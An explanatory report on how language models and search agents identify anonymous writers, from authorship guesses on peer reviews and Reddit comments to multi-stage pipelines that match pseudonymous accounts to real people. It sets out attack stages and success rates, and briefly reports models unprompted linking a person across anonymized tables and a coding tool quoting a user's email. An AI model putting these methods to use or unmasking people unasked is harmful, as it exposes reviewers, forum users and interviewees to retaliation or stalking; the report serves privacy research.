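The press covered the story within days. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) describes a test by the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel and from a eulogy with some biographical details removed. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from a book he published in 2019. His result is much weaker evidence, since Claude's training data could have included the book.

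In *Claude knows who you are*, the programmer Patrick Stevens reports a more surprising result, because Stevens, unlike Piper, McArdle and Chivers, has not published a great deal. Claude named Stevens from two new paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move, a subject on which Stevens had posted perhaps three passing comments. The wording of the question also revealed a little about the writer, but Claude could not name Stevens from the question alone.

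Stevens's success rate then fell from about 90% to about 15% overnight, for no reason anyone could find. Other people posted mixed results under *Claude knows who you are* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI where Stevens had shared the test. The model named some of them at once, but it misidentified others as better-known members of the same community, and one as a writer he or she strongly dislikes. Someone with four successes and four failures thought the successes had more to do with subject matter than with style.

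Another commenter pointed out the main problem with all these reports. If a thousand people try the test and it works for ten, those ten will post that anonymity is over, and the other 990 won't post.

In a follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, Stevens reported that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused more often and never guessed the right name when it did answer. A better-known blogger found that it failed to name the author of one text, even with twenty guesses, but succeeded with 500 words of another. Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained the model to hide the skill or the model had got worse at it. Later Claude models are very good at the task.

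The most careful of these small tests is Järviniemi's *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* ("truesight" is slang for this ability). Järviniemi, a Finnish mathematician who writes about AI, used texts less than two months old that had never been online, and sent them to the model with no account information attached. He also ran the same input many times. In 30 runs on a few sentences of chat, Claude named Järviniemi 12 times, gave the right surname with the wrong first name once, and named a better-known Finnish writer 17 times. A single run could therefore have made Claude seem either able or unable to identify him.

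Järviniemi then gradually cut a 500-word essay from the end until Claude stopped recognizing it. Removing one sentence lowered the score from 6 out of 12 to 0. He took this as a sign that Claude was using style, because the sentence has an unusual construction. But the sentence also describes a personal worry about what other people would dismiss, so the result doesn't clearly show whether Claude used style or content.

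Claude also seems to favour certain names. When Järviniemi submitted a single bland sentence about a conversation with his mother and insisted on a guess, the most common answer was Scott Alexander. A model with this tendency will score well on Scott Alexander's unsigned posts even if it doesn't recognize his writing.

### A test on 18,677 texts

Desai and colleagues tested five models on a sample large enough to estimate a success rate. They showed the models one text at a time and asked for the author's name, or the username for Reddit comments. The models had no web access, tools, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing to compare. Every text was either private or newer than the models' stated training data. The table shows the share of texts whose author each model identified correctly.

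| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 peer reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Other private peer reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Research papers (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
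| Stories | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Public peer reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

The strongest evidence here comes from the 2020 reviews for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or who wrote them, so no model could have memorized the answers. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had been a program co-chair of the conference and had ethics approval to study its reviews. He ran this part alone and did not share the reviews with his colleagues. There were 3,342 reviewers, so a random pick from the full list would be right about 0.03% of the time. The 55.5% accuracy allows for abbreviated first names and missing middle names. With exact matching, it is 50.2%.

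Reviewers need anonymity because the people whose papers they reject may later review their grant applications or sit on their hiring committees. Earlier methods mostly threatened the anonymity of paper authors rather than reviewers. Desai and colleagues cite a 2003 study that identified who wrote 40–45% of papers from the citations alone, and later systems that reached 73% with the text and references. A review is usually much shorter than a paper and has few references, if any.

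ICML reviewers are published researchers, so the 55% rate is weak evidence about the general public. The public reviews come from 47 journals in other fields and have a wider mix of authors, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in only 21% of them. The public reviews include 90 for *Nature* and its sister journals, which tend to recruit prominent experts, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 78% of those.

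Four of the researchers and two doctoral students wrote the other 398 private reviews. With only six reviewers, a couple of easily recognized people can account for much of the model's overall success. Opus 5.5 named the two most senior reviewers on 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four on 23% of theirs.

The Reddit comments came from 870 accounts in 32 communities. Each comment was at least 200 words long, and the researchers had removed any that contained a form of the username, a link to a personal page or a sensitive disclosure. The models gave usernames rather than legal names. In Ines's case, a model would read her clinic review and answer with her forum username. A manager would still have to work out who owns the account, but six years of posts about night shifts and rowing would help.

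Accuracy on Reddit depended heavily on how much the user had posted in the same community over a year.

| Posts and comments in the community | Comments tested | Named by Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

The overall figure of 31% therefore exaggerates the risk to a typical user, because the busiest accounts supplied more of the comments. Giving each account equal weight lowers it to 24%. The rate also varied by community. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of comments in a forum for C++ programmers and 13% in one for questions about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train on more text from programming forums because it helps with coding.

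The models ran at their default settings. Fable 5.2 and DeepSeek used more reasoning effort by default than the other three, so the gaps between models partly reflect the settings. The models rarely refused.

### Content, style and citations

A model could name a paper's author just by knowing who works on the topic. To test how well this works, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that appeared to be entirely human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked for two researchers who work on the problem. Then they gave the model the main text and asked who wrote it.

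| What Opus 5.5 saw | Named at least one co-author |
|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Main text | 76% |

So the topic alone did not help the model much. Writing style doesn't explain all of the remaining improvement, because an abstract also states the exact problem and method, and the main text still had its citations, which often point to the authors' earlier work. With 34 papers, each one changes the result by about 3 percentage points.

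The same check is cleaner on peer reviews, because the reviewer didn't write the abstract. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time when shown only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and 28% of the time when shown the review, so nearly all of the identifying information was in the review.

Reviewers are easier to identify when they cite their own papers. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of the public reviews with such citations and 17% of those without them. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained a self-citation, so self-citations can't explain most of the successes. The gap is also somewhat misleading, because the reviews without self-citations include many written by AI. Excluding the AI-written reviews raised Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy on that group from 12.5% to 24.6%.

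The models' explanations mix style and content. Fable 5.2 recognized a new story by Joyce Carol Oates from its clipped sentences, its menacing dialogue without quotation marks, and its subject. In a signed review for *Nature Sustainability*, it noted the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's view of whether economic growth makes people happier, and British spelling with slightly non-native grammar. Together these details act as a quasi-identifier, like the combination of zip code and birth date in Sweeney's work.

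Such explanations may not give the model's real reasons. ChatGPT's explanation to Piper was that the old college essay was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy. Desai and colleagues had a model with web search check 5,414 factual claims from explanations of the ICML reviews, and it found support for 96% of them. The newer models' explanations were therefore more accurate than the ones Piper got, but a true fact about a reviewer may still have played no part in the model's answer.

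Fable 5.2 also did better on longer stories, naming the right author for 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Each group had only about 30 stories, and better-known authors may have written more of the long ones.

A list of candidates makes the task much easier. ICML publishes the names of its reviewers, apart from those who opt out. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the 2020 list, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers weren't on the list. Fable 5.2 therefore picked the right name about nine times in ten when the reviewer was listed. Conferences could better protect their reviewers by not publishing such lists.

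### How well the model knows the writer

A model's rating of its familiarity with a person is the best predictor of whether it can name them. Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username, asked it twice to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3, and averaged the two ratings. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it rated 0 and 76% of those it rated 3.

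Familiarity ratings predicted identification better than more obvious measures of exposure. When Opus 5.5 identified one Reddit account but not another, the identified account had the higher familiarity rating 89% of the time and more posts 78% of the time, counting ties as half. Academic fame, measured by citation count, was a poor guide to how often Fable 5.2 recognized an ICML reviewer (a correlation of 0.11). How often the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in a public collection of training text was a better guide (0.31).

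In fiction too, better-known writers were easier to identify. Fable 5.2 named the author for all 34 stories by writers with at least 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, for half of the stories by writers with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and for 4% of the stories by writers with no Goodreads page.

This explains much of the disagreement over Opus 4.7, since the test worked for people with a lot of writing online and usually failed for their friends who had written less there. It also separates this kind of attribution from stylometry, for which the clinic manager needs samples of Ines's writing. A language model may have already been trained on such samples. If it hasn't, it has nothing to compare the review with, although more reasoning effort can help with people it has learned only a little about.

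Anyone can ask a model to rate their own name and usernames, but a low score is only partly reassuring. Gemini 4 Argon correctly named the accounts behind 126 Reddit comments, and 70 of those comments came from accounts it had rated below 1.5. It had only a 6% chance of naming any one of these little-known accounts, but there were many of them.

A model that knows someone's writing can also imitate it. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and the name of the community. They then asked it who had written the comments. It attributed at least one fake to the intended user for 45% of the 166 accounts that it had rated as familiar and recognized from real comments, and for none of the 149 that it had neither rated as familiar nor recognized. Nobody tested whether the fakes would fool people, but an unsigned text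 that sounds like Ines could be someone else's imitation.

### Setting up a fair test

The test should use text that the model can't have been trained on, and private writing is the safest choice. Recent writing is nearly as good, but a company's stated cutoff date usually covers only the first and largest stage of training, and later stages may use newer text. Desai and colleagues therefore collected public texts that appeared after the release of Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Fable 5.2 came out about ten days after they finished collecting, so for that model the public results, unlike those from the private reviews, depend on its stated cutoff of June 2026.

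Related text in a model's training data can also give away the author. Järviniemi had posted code for a card game online in January 2026, about when Opus 4.7's training data ended, and one of the test essays mentioned the game. When he removed the paragraph that mentioned it and ran the test again, Claude still named him six times out of six.

As with photos, the model must have no information about the person asking, and private chat modes don't guarantee this. In the LessWrong discussion, users found that their saved custom instructions carried over into private chats, and one found that Claude had access to the user's approximate city. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address while identifying a text that person had written, so the team moved the main tests to the API.

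AI-written text should be removed from the sample, or at least reported separately. The AI detector Pangram flagged 770 of the 1,559 public reviews as AI-generated, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of those. Leaving them out raised its score on public reviews from 21% to 39%. Both scores are useful, because 21% applies to the mix of reviews that journals now receive, while 39% reflects the risk to a reviewer who still writes them personally.

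It also helps to include texts by people who probably don't appear in the model's training data. If the model keeps attributing these texts to the same few bloggers, those names are its default guesses, and correctly naming those bloggers on other texts is weaker evidence that it can recognize their writing.

Finally, each text needs several runs. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments, and overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but individual answers varied more. Of the 1,240 comments with five valid answers, Fable 5.2 was right every time on 310, wrong every time on 784, and right on only some runs on 146. Repeating the question exposes unstable guesses, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. Fable 5.2 gave the same answer in all five runs for 404 comments, and 94 of those answers (23%) were wrong.

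## Testing how well a model identifies a person from scattered details

Researchers can't check whether a model has correctly identified a truly anonymous person, because they would already need to know who that person is. If a model read Ines's six years of forum posts and answered with her full name, a researcher couldn't tell whether it was right, though Ines could. By contrast, GPS records can confirm where a photo was taken, and a conference can look up who wrote a review.

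Researchers use two substitutes. One is to find people who are not anonymous, such as forum users whose profiles link to their LinkedIn pages, delete everything that names them, and see whether a model can still identify them. This gives researchers reliable answers to check the model against, but people who publish such links evidently don't mind being found. They have probably also written more freely about their employer and town than someone who wanted to stay anonymous would.

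The other way to test this is to cut one account's history in two, pretend that the halves belong to different accounts, and ask a model to match them. This works for any busy account, including one whose owner never reveals their name. However, the same person wrote both halves under one username on one site, and had no reason to act differently in the second half. If Ines opened a second account to complain about her employer, she would probably avoid mentioning rowing.

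Lermen and colleagues used both substitutes in February 2026, and their results are still the main reference point.

### Searching the open web

Lermen and colleagues studied 338 people who had linked their LinkedIn profile in their public bio on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers and people who work at start-ups. A model summarized each person's posts, then removed anything that would lead straight to them in a web search, such as personal websites, social media handles and code repositories. It kept employers, universities, home towns, hobbies, local businesses and colleagues' names. Under these rules, Ines's profile would lose her username but could keep the name of her clinic.

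The researchers gave each profile to an agent, a model that can run web searches and decide what to look up next. It correctly named 226 of the 338 people (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision), and it abstained on almost all the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, for work that could take a human investigator hours. The researchers withheld the agent and its prompts to prevent misuse, so other teams can't repeat the test exactly.

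The agent scored lower in two smaller tests on Reddit. It correctly named 13 of 25 academics and misidentified 5, a precision of 72%. Among 36 people who had asked for feedback on their résumés in a forum for software engineers, it correctly named 9 and misidentified 1. With the direct identifiers removed, many of the engineers' comments were general career talk that didn't mention an employer or a project.

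### Interview transcripts

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some identifying details. The participants are unnamed, which makes them more realistic targets than the Hacker News users, but there is no public list of their identities to check a model's guesses against.

The 125 scientists among them were especially exposed because the interviewer had asked each one to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output, and used follow-up questions to draw out more detail. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out the 24 transcripts that mentioned a publication and had a model with web search look for it. The model reported very high confidence in seven cases. Li compared those transcripts with the publications and accepted six of the matches.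 Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. A matching paper usually narrows the search to its authors, but some of the matches were theses, which have only one author.

Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers rejected two because they contradicted the transcript, and judged the other nine correct. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, confirmed six scientists. They don't know whether these are the same six that Li found, because neither team disclosed any names. All three counts depend on the judgement of researchers who already had a candidate, which makes it easy to overlook a poor fit.

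For the full set of 1,250, the share is much smaller. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, got confident answers for 124 transcripts on the first pass, but 60 of those answers pointed to Anthropic's dataset instead of a person. They repeated the search and kept only the people who came up in at least three of four runs. That left 43, or 3.4% of the transcripts, and scientists were again the most exposed. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's method to the same transcripts and kept 53, including cases that led only to a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. There is no answer key to show which count is more accurate.

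Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to having their raw transcripts published, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

Ko and colleagues used records from their own group so that they could check an agent's answers for certain. They gave the agent 30 ChatGPT conversations from no more than 12 people, with the names masked, and it correctly named one of those people. They also gave it 40 search histories that AOL had released in 2006, and found public evidence to support 10 of its identifications. They had picked histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so the person behind a typical history would be harder to identify.

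### Invented interviews with real people

Wen and Li then built a test that resembles the Anthropic interviews but for which they knew the correct answers. They started with 822 people who had taken questions from the public on a Reddit forum, where they had introduced themselves and linked to their own web pages. A model wrote an invented interview for each person, including facts from those pages but leaving out names. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time. Because the answers were on the forum, the researchers blocked the forum from the search results.

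They tested 15 combinations of model and settings. The best five, including two with open-weight models that anyone can download and run, named 47% to 48% of the people. A model could suggest several names, and its answer counted as correct if any of them was right. For the six strongest combinations, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those the model had marked as high-confidence. An attacker could therefore discard most of the wrong names without checking any of them. They did not test any Claude models, although Claude Fable 5.2 was the best at naming authors in the tests by Desai and colleagues.

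Without web search, three open-weight models named 15% to 28% of the people from memory, while GPT-4.1 Mini, which isn't a reasoning model, named 2.8%.

Search logs show that in nearly half of its successes, the open-weight model Kimi K3 searched for the right name before that name had appeared in any result. It had already guessed who the person was and was checking. In most of the others, it found the name in its search results. When the researchers reran these cases without web search, Kimi K3 still named 81% of the people it had guessed before, but only 25% of those whose names it had found in search results.

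The models that searched struggled mainly to find the right page. Even the best model found the person's name in its search results for only 53% of the interviews. When the name came up, the models gave the right answer 91% of the time.

Recall varied widely by occupation. Counting only high-confidence answers, it averaged 51% for professors and 6% for actors. A professor's institution, research field and publications are all online and together identify one person, whereas an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

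The 822 people were also unusually visible. More than 40% were journalists, filmmakers or company heads, and all of them had web pages with facts about themselves. The model was told to work those facts into the interview. This probably explains much of the gap between 48% here and 3.4% for the real transcripts, although the search of the real transcripts also used a smaller model and a stricter rule for success. Wen and Li warn against reading their results as an estimate of the risk to the general population.

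### Finding a known person's account

A stalker might start with a name and look for the person's hidden account. To test this kind of search, Lermen and colleagues removed names and links from the bios of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, then searched those accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. Because the pool of candidates was fixed, they could vary the confidence threshold and measure what each of the method's four stages contributed.

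1. **Extract.** A model reads everything a person has posted and writes a short profile.
2. **Search.** Software converts each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. **Reason.** A cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100 or abstains. A stronger reasoning model then checks that choice.
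4. **Calibrate.** The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the researchers discard matches below a threshold.

The table shows recall at two levels of precision.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Embedding search is good at producing a shortlist, but the closest account is often the wrong one, and the similarity score is a poor guide to which matches to trust. Reasoning helps most where false alarms must be rare. (These results are for high reasoning effort. With low effort, recall at 99% precision was 36.0%.)

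The 45.1% figure is uncertain. It represents about 445 correct matches, and 99% precision allows only four or five wrong ones, so a few confident mistakes can move the threshold a long way. When the researchers studied the effect of pool size, they got 33.0% for the full pool at the same precision.

The classical method adapts Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix ratings. It checks each person against a list of 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and gives more weight to the rare ones. This list is a crude summary of years of conversation, so the 0.1% figure doesn't mean the method is useless in general.

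Ko and colleagues compared language models with the classical method on the original Netflix data, using pools of 1,000 subscribers. Given eight slightly inaccurate ratings, GPT-5 and the classical method each found about 99% of the subscribers. Given two, GPT-5 found 79%, the classical method 60% and Claude 4.5 53%. (The paper's summary gives 56% for the classical method, from a version that allowed for date errors of up to 14 days, although the researchers had introduced errors of up to 21.) So language models add little when plenty of structured data is available. Their big advantage on Hacker News comes from being able to use ordinary writing.

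Models sometimes match people across records without being asked. In another test, Ko and colleagues gave models two tables of ten records each, one of them anonymized, with exactly one person in both. They asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. The match is easy in tables this small, but an analyst could unmask a customer this way without trying to.

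### Larger candidate pools

Recall falls slowly as the pool grows. For the LinkedIn profiles, Lermen and colleagues measured these rates at 90% precision.

| Candidate accounts | Embedding search | Embedding search and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |

They fitted a line to the results with reasoning, where N is the number of accounts in the pool:

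Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

Recall therefore falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the pool. If that trend continued, recall would be 45% with a million accounts and 27% with 100 million. Nobody has tested pools that large, and the figures also apply only if every person has an account in the pool, which a stalker can't know in advance.

### Shared films and split histories

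Lermen and colleagues tested how much someone has to reveal to be identified, using 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in the site's main film community and in at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each user's comments in the main community and in the smaller ones as two separate accounts, reduced each account to the person's film reviews, and tried to match the two. The table shows recall by the number of films a user had mentioned in both places.

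| Films in common | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| All users | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Taste in films is therefore a weak clue to most people's identity, but a strong one for the few who talk about films constantly. The overall rate would have been lower if the researchers had included users with no films in common.

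Whole comment histories reveal more. For another test, the researchers split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users by date and removed a year of comments from the middle, so that users would not be discussing the same news in both halves. A model reduced each half to a list of lasting traits, such as home town, job, pets and hobbies. The researchers then looked for each user's later half in a pool of 10,000.

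| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method, using only the communities a user posted in | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Embedding search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| A model also picks from the 15 closest | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| A model also ranks the matches against each other | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The last row comes from a kind of tournament, in which a model repeatedly compares two proposed matches and picks the more plausible one, until each match has a rating. This requires many targets, so it would suit someone unmasking accounts in bulk. Someone looking only for Ines couldn't use it, so the 47.8% in the row above is a better guide to that risk.

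All these users had been active for at least three years and had written at least 100 comments in each half. Someone with a dozen posts would be much harder to match. Ines, who has posted about night shifts and rowing for six years, is more like the people in the test.

Chatbot conversations can be linked in a similar way. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) gives an example of an attack linking two conversations that one person held five months apart, from more than 40,000 candidates.

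### Are the targets too easy?

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their Hacker News tests may overestimate recall, because people who link their accounts to LinkedIn may be easier to identify than others. They argue that the rate of false alarms should still be similar for other people, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about an average profile. They conclude that when the method names someone, the name is likely to be right in any setting.

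The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the premise is true. In the open-web test, the agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly. Suppose it tried 338 people who were more cautious, and again named 25 incorrectly but only 25 correctly. Its rate of false alarms would be unchanged, but its precision would fall from 90% to 50%.

Precision also appears to vary between groups. Lermen and colleagues measured 72% precision for the Reddit academics, though from only 18 names. Wen and Li found that 90% of the models' high-confidence names were correct for professors and 48% for actors. Precision measured on programmers with public profiles is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a name for someone like Ines.

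The researchers' other reply is that their methods worked in several different settings. This is more convincing, because the users whose histories were split had not linked their accounts to anything, and the method still matched many of them. But in that test the method only matched two halves of the same account, and did not identify anyone by name.

Models may also have seen the Hacker News and Reddit posts in training. Lermen and colleagues think this is likely, but they point out that more reasoning improved the results, so memorization can't fully explain them. An attacker would also benefit from anything the model had memorized.

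### Ordinary pseudonymous accounts

In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 250 active Reddit users, whether or not their accounts were linked to a real name. Their system, AutoProfiler, uses one agent to plan, one to collect posts, one to extract personal details and one to resolve contradictions. Using GPT-4, it found an average of 86 details per user. The researchers checked a sample of 1,000 details and agreed with nearly all of them, but the users did not confirm them.

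Fewer than 5% of the users had given an explicit identifier such as a name. Users who shared sensitive information, for example about their health or family, tended to give fewer identifying details. So the people who would be harmed most by being identified may be harder to identify than the average user.

AutoProfiler builds profiles but doesn't search for names. To test whether its profiles could lead to a person, Du and colleagues entered the details of the ten most identifiable users into LinkedIn's search filters. This left fewer than five candidates for each user, and only one candidate for a user whose location, occupation, education and gender were entered. That candidate's age and language also fitted, which supports the match but doesn't prove it. One apparent success among the ten most identifiable users is a low rate, though an agent with web search could have looked well beyond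 LinkedIn.

The system scored far higher on Twitter, where GPT-4 used the system's profiles to name 92% of the people behind verified accounts. These people were public figures, and the prompt told GPT-4 to look for one. Building a profile took about 30 seconds and cost 59 cents, compared with roughly an hour for a human.

### Court rulings

Language models did worst at identifying people in anonymized court rulings. For *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) worked with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which knew the real names and could check the models' answers. This largely solved the problem of not knowing the correct answers, but few researchers have that option. In 7,673 rulings from 2019, the models re-identified one person.

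The models had no web search, and the successful ones were small models trained on legal text. The researchers tried GPT-4 on only 50 rulings, and it kept answering that the person's name was not in the text. It did much better on Wikipedia biographies with the names masked, where one of its five guesses contained at least part of the right name 71% of the time. But those biographies are of well-known people, and the articles were probably in GPT-4's training data.

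Nyffenegger and colleagues had, however, identified the people in seven rulings themselves by slowly piecing together newspaper reports. When they gave GPT-4 a collection of articles that included those reports, it identified the people in five of the seven rulings, although it gave the full name in only one case. It missed the two that the researchers had found easiest.

In 2023 the researchers had to collect the newspaper reports for the model, about 100 for each ruling. An agent with web search can now search for them itself, so the single success in 7,673 rulings is no longer good evidence that anonymized rulings are safe.

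## How much more reasoning compute helps

A model may identify more people than its predecessor because it learned more in training, thinks for longer, has better tools or gets more attempts. To measure what thinking adds, a test has to change only the reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers.

Many comparisons change several things at once. GPT-4.1 beat the reasoning model o4-mini on DoxBench, for example, but the two also differ in what they learned in training, so the result doesn't show how much thinking helps.

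The authorship results have a similar problem. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 31% of Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, but Fable 5.2 ran at high effort and Opus 5.5 at medium. Desai and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 at both settings on a smaller sample. Going from medium to high effort raised its accuracy by less than two percentage points, regardless of its familiarity with the accounts. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the newer model rather than the extra reasoning.

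### Naming the author of a comment

The smaller sample had 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, chosen to range from very familiar to the models to completely unfamiliar. Three models processed the comments at several effort settings. The table groups the accounts by each model's own familiarity rating (0 to 3) and shows accuracy at the lowest and highest settings tested.

| Familiarity with the account | Fable 5.2, low to max | Opus 5.5, low to max | Gemini 4 Argon, none to high |
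|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar (0–0.5) | 0.0% to 7.7% (+8.0) | 0.0% to 0.5% (+0.5) | 4.8% to 8.4% (+3.5) |
| A little familiar (0.75–1.5) | 8.0% to 38.2% (+35.8) | 11.2% to 33.6% (+21.4) | 27.6% to 40.0% (+12.4) |
| Moderately familiar (1.75–2.5) | 69.7% to 84.9% (+11.9) | 61.0% to 76.0% (+14.5) | 57.4% to 64.2% (+6.8) |
| Very familiar (2.75–3) | 88.1% to 89.0% (−1.4) | 76.0% to 87.8% (+11.8) | 70.5% to 81.5% (+11.0) |

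The gains in brackets cover only the accounts for which the model gave valid answers at both settings, so they can differ from the gap between the two percentages. Readers can't use the table to compare models, because the groups depend on each model's ratings and so contain different accounts for each model.

More thinking clearly helps. With the unfamiliar accounts excluded, the gain was 11.2 points for Fable 5.2 (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 16.4), 15.5 for Opus 5.5 (10.3 to 20.8) and 9.1 for Gemini 4 Argon (3.4 to 15.1).

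It is less certain that thinking helps most with accounts a model knows a little. Fable 5.2's gain of 35.8 points is based on 19 accounts, so it named only about seven more. Desai and colleagues also ran at least part of this comparison through Claude Code, where Fable 5.2 declines to answer far more often. On the full set of 1,258 Reddit comments, it gave no answer to 323 through Claude Code and 14 through the API. Gemini 4 Argon's gain was nearly the same on accounts it knew a little and accounts it knew very well. Fable 5.2 may have gained nothing on the best-known accounts because it already named almost 90% of them at low effort.

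Most of the Claude models' improvement came at the top setting. Leaving out unfamiliar accounts again, Fable 5.2 scored 67.5% at low effort, 68.9% at medium, 69.8% at high and 80.2% at max. Opus 5.5 rose from 51.9% at low to 56.0% at high and 68.7% at max. A test that stopped at high effort would have shown little benefit. The smaller gains below max may be noise, since Opus 5.5's accuracy on another set of 176 texts ranged from 21.6% to 25.6% over three identical runs.

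No model ran at max reasoning effort in the main authorship tests, so the results may understate how well models can identify authors at higher effort, especially people like Ines, whom a model might know only slightly from a few years on one forum.

Reasoning can't replace knowledge a model lacks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running at high effort, named the writers of only 5% of the Reddit comments. Desai and colleagues read its visible reasoning and found mostly hedging and indecision.

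### Why thinking helps a model remember

It is less obvious why thinking helps a model recall a name than why it helps with a proof, because recall has no steps that build on one another. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using factual questions such as the year a particular inventor entered a hall of fame. They used three models whose thinking can be switched on and off, so that the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions.

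Researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question, with thinking on and off, and measured how often at least one was right. All three models did better with thinking on, and the gap often widened as the number of answers grew. If thinking only made a model more likely to pick an answer it would have found anyway, the gap should have shrunk, because the model would eventually have found that answer without thinking. Thinking seems to help models recall facts that repeated guessing rarely produces. In one of the two question sets, about 90% of the questions needed only a single fact, and there was no sign that thinking helped more with the complex ones.

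Part of the benefit comes from extra computation, regardless of what the thinking contains. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. First-answer accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on the harder of two question sets, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. With its real thinking, the model scored only slightly higher, at about 28% and 57%. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the length mattered. But on the harder set, accuracy fell once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words).

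The rest of the benefit comes from recalling related facts. Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The researchers then switched thinking off and gave the model the facts from its earlier reasoning, leaving out any that revealed the answer, and it again named the right king. With filler text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Over many sampled answers, short lists of recalled facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

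Recalled facts can also be false. On the harder set, 41.4% of the model's final answers were right when all the facts in its reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. A model that wrongly recalls that a Reddit user lives in Leeds could therefore name the wrong account.

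*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly from facts it hasn't stored. With thinking, models built for it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts and only 5% to 15% of the others. This fits the Reddit results, where thinking helped much more with slightly known accounts than with unfamiliar ones.

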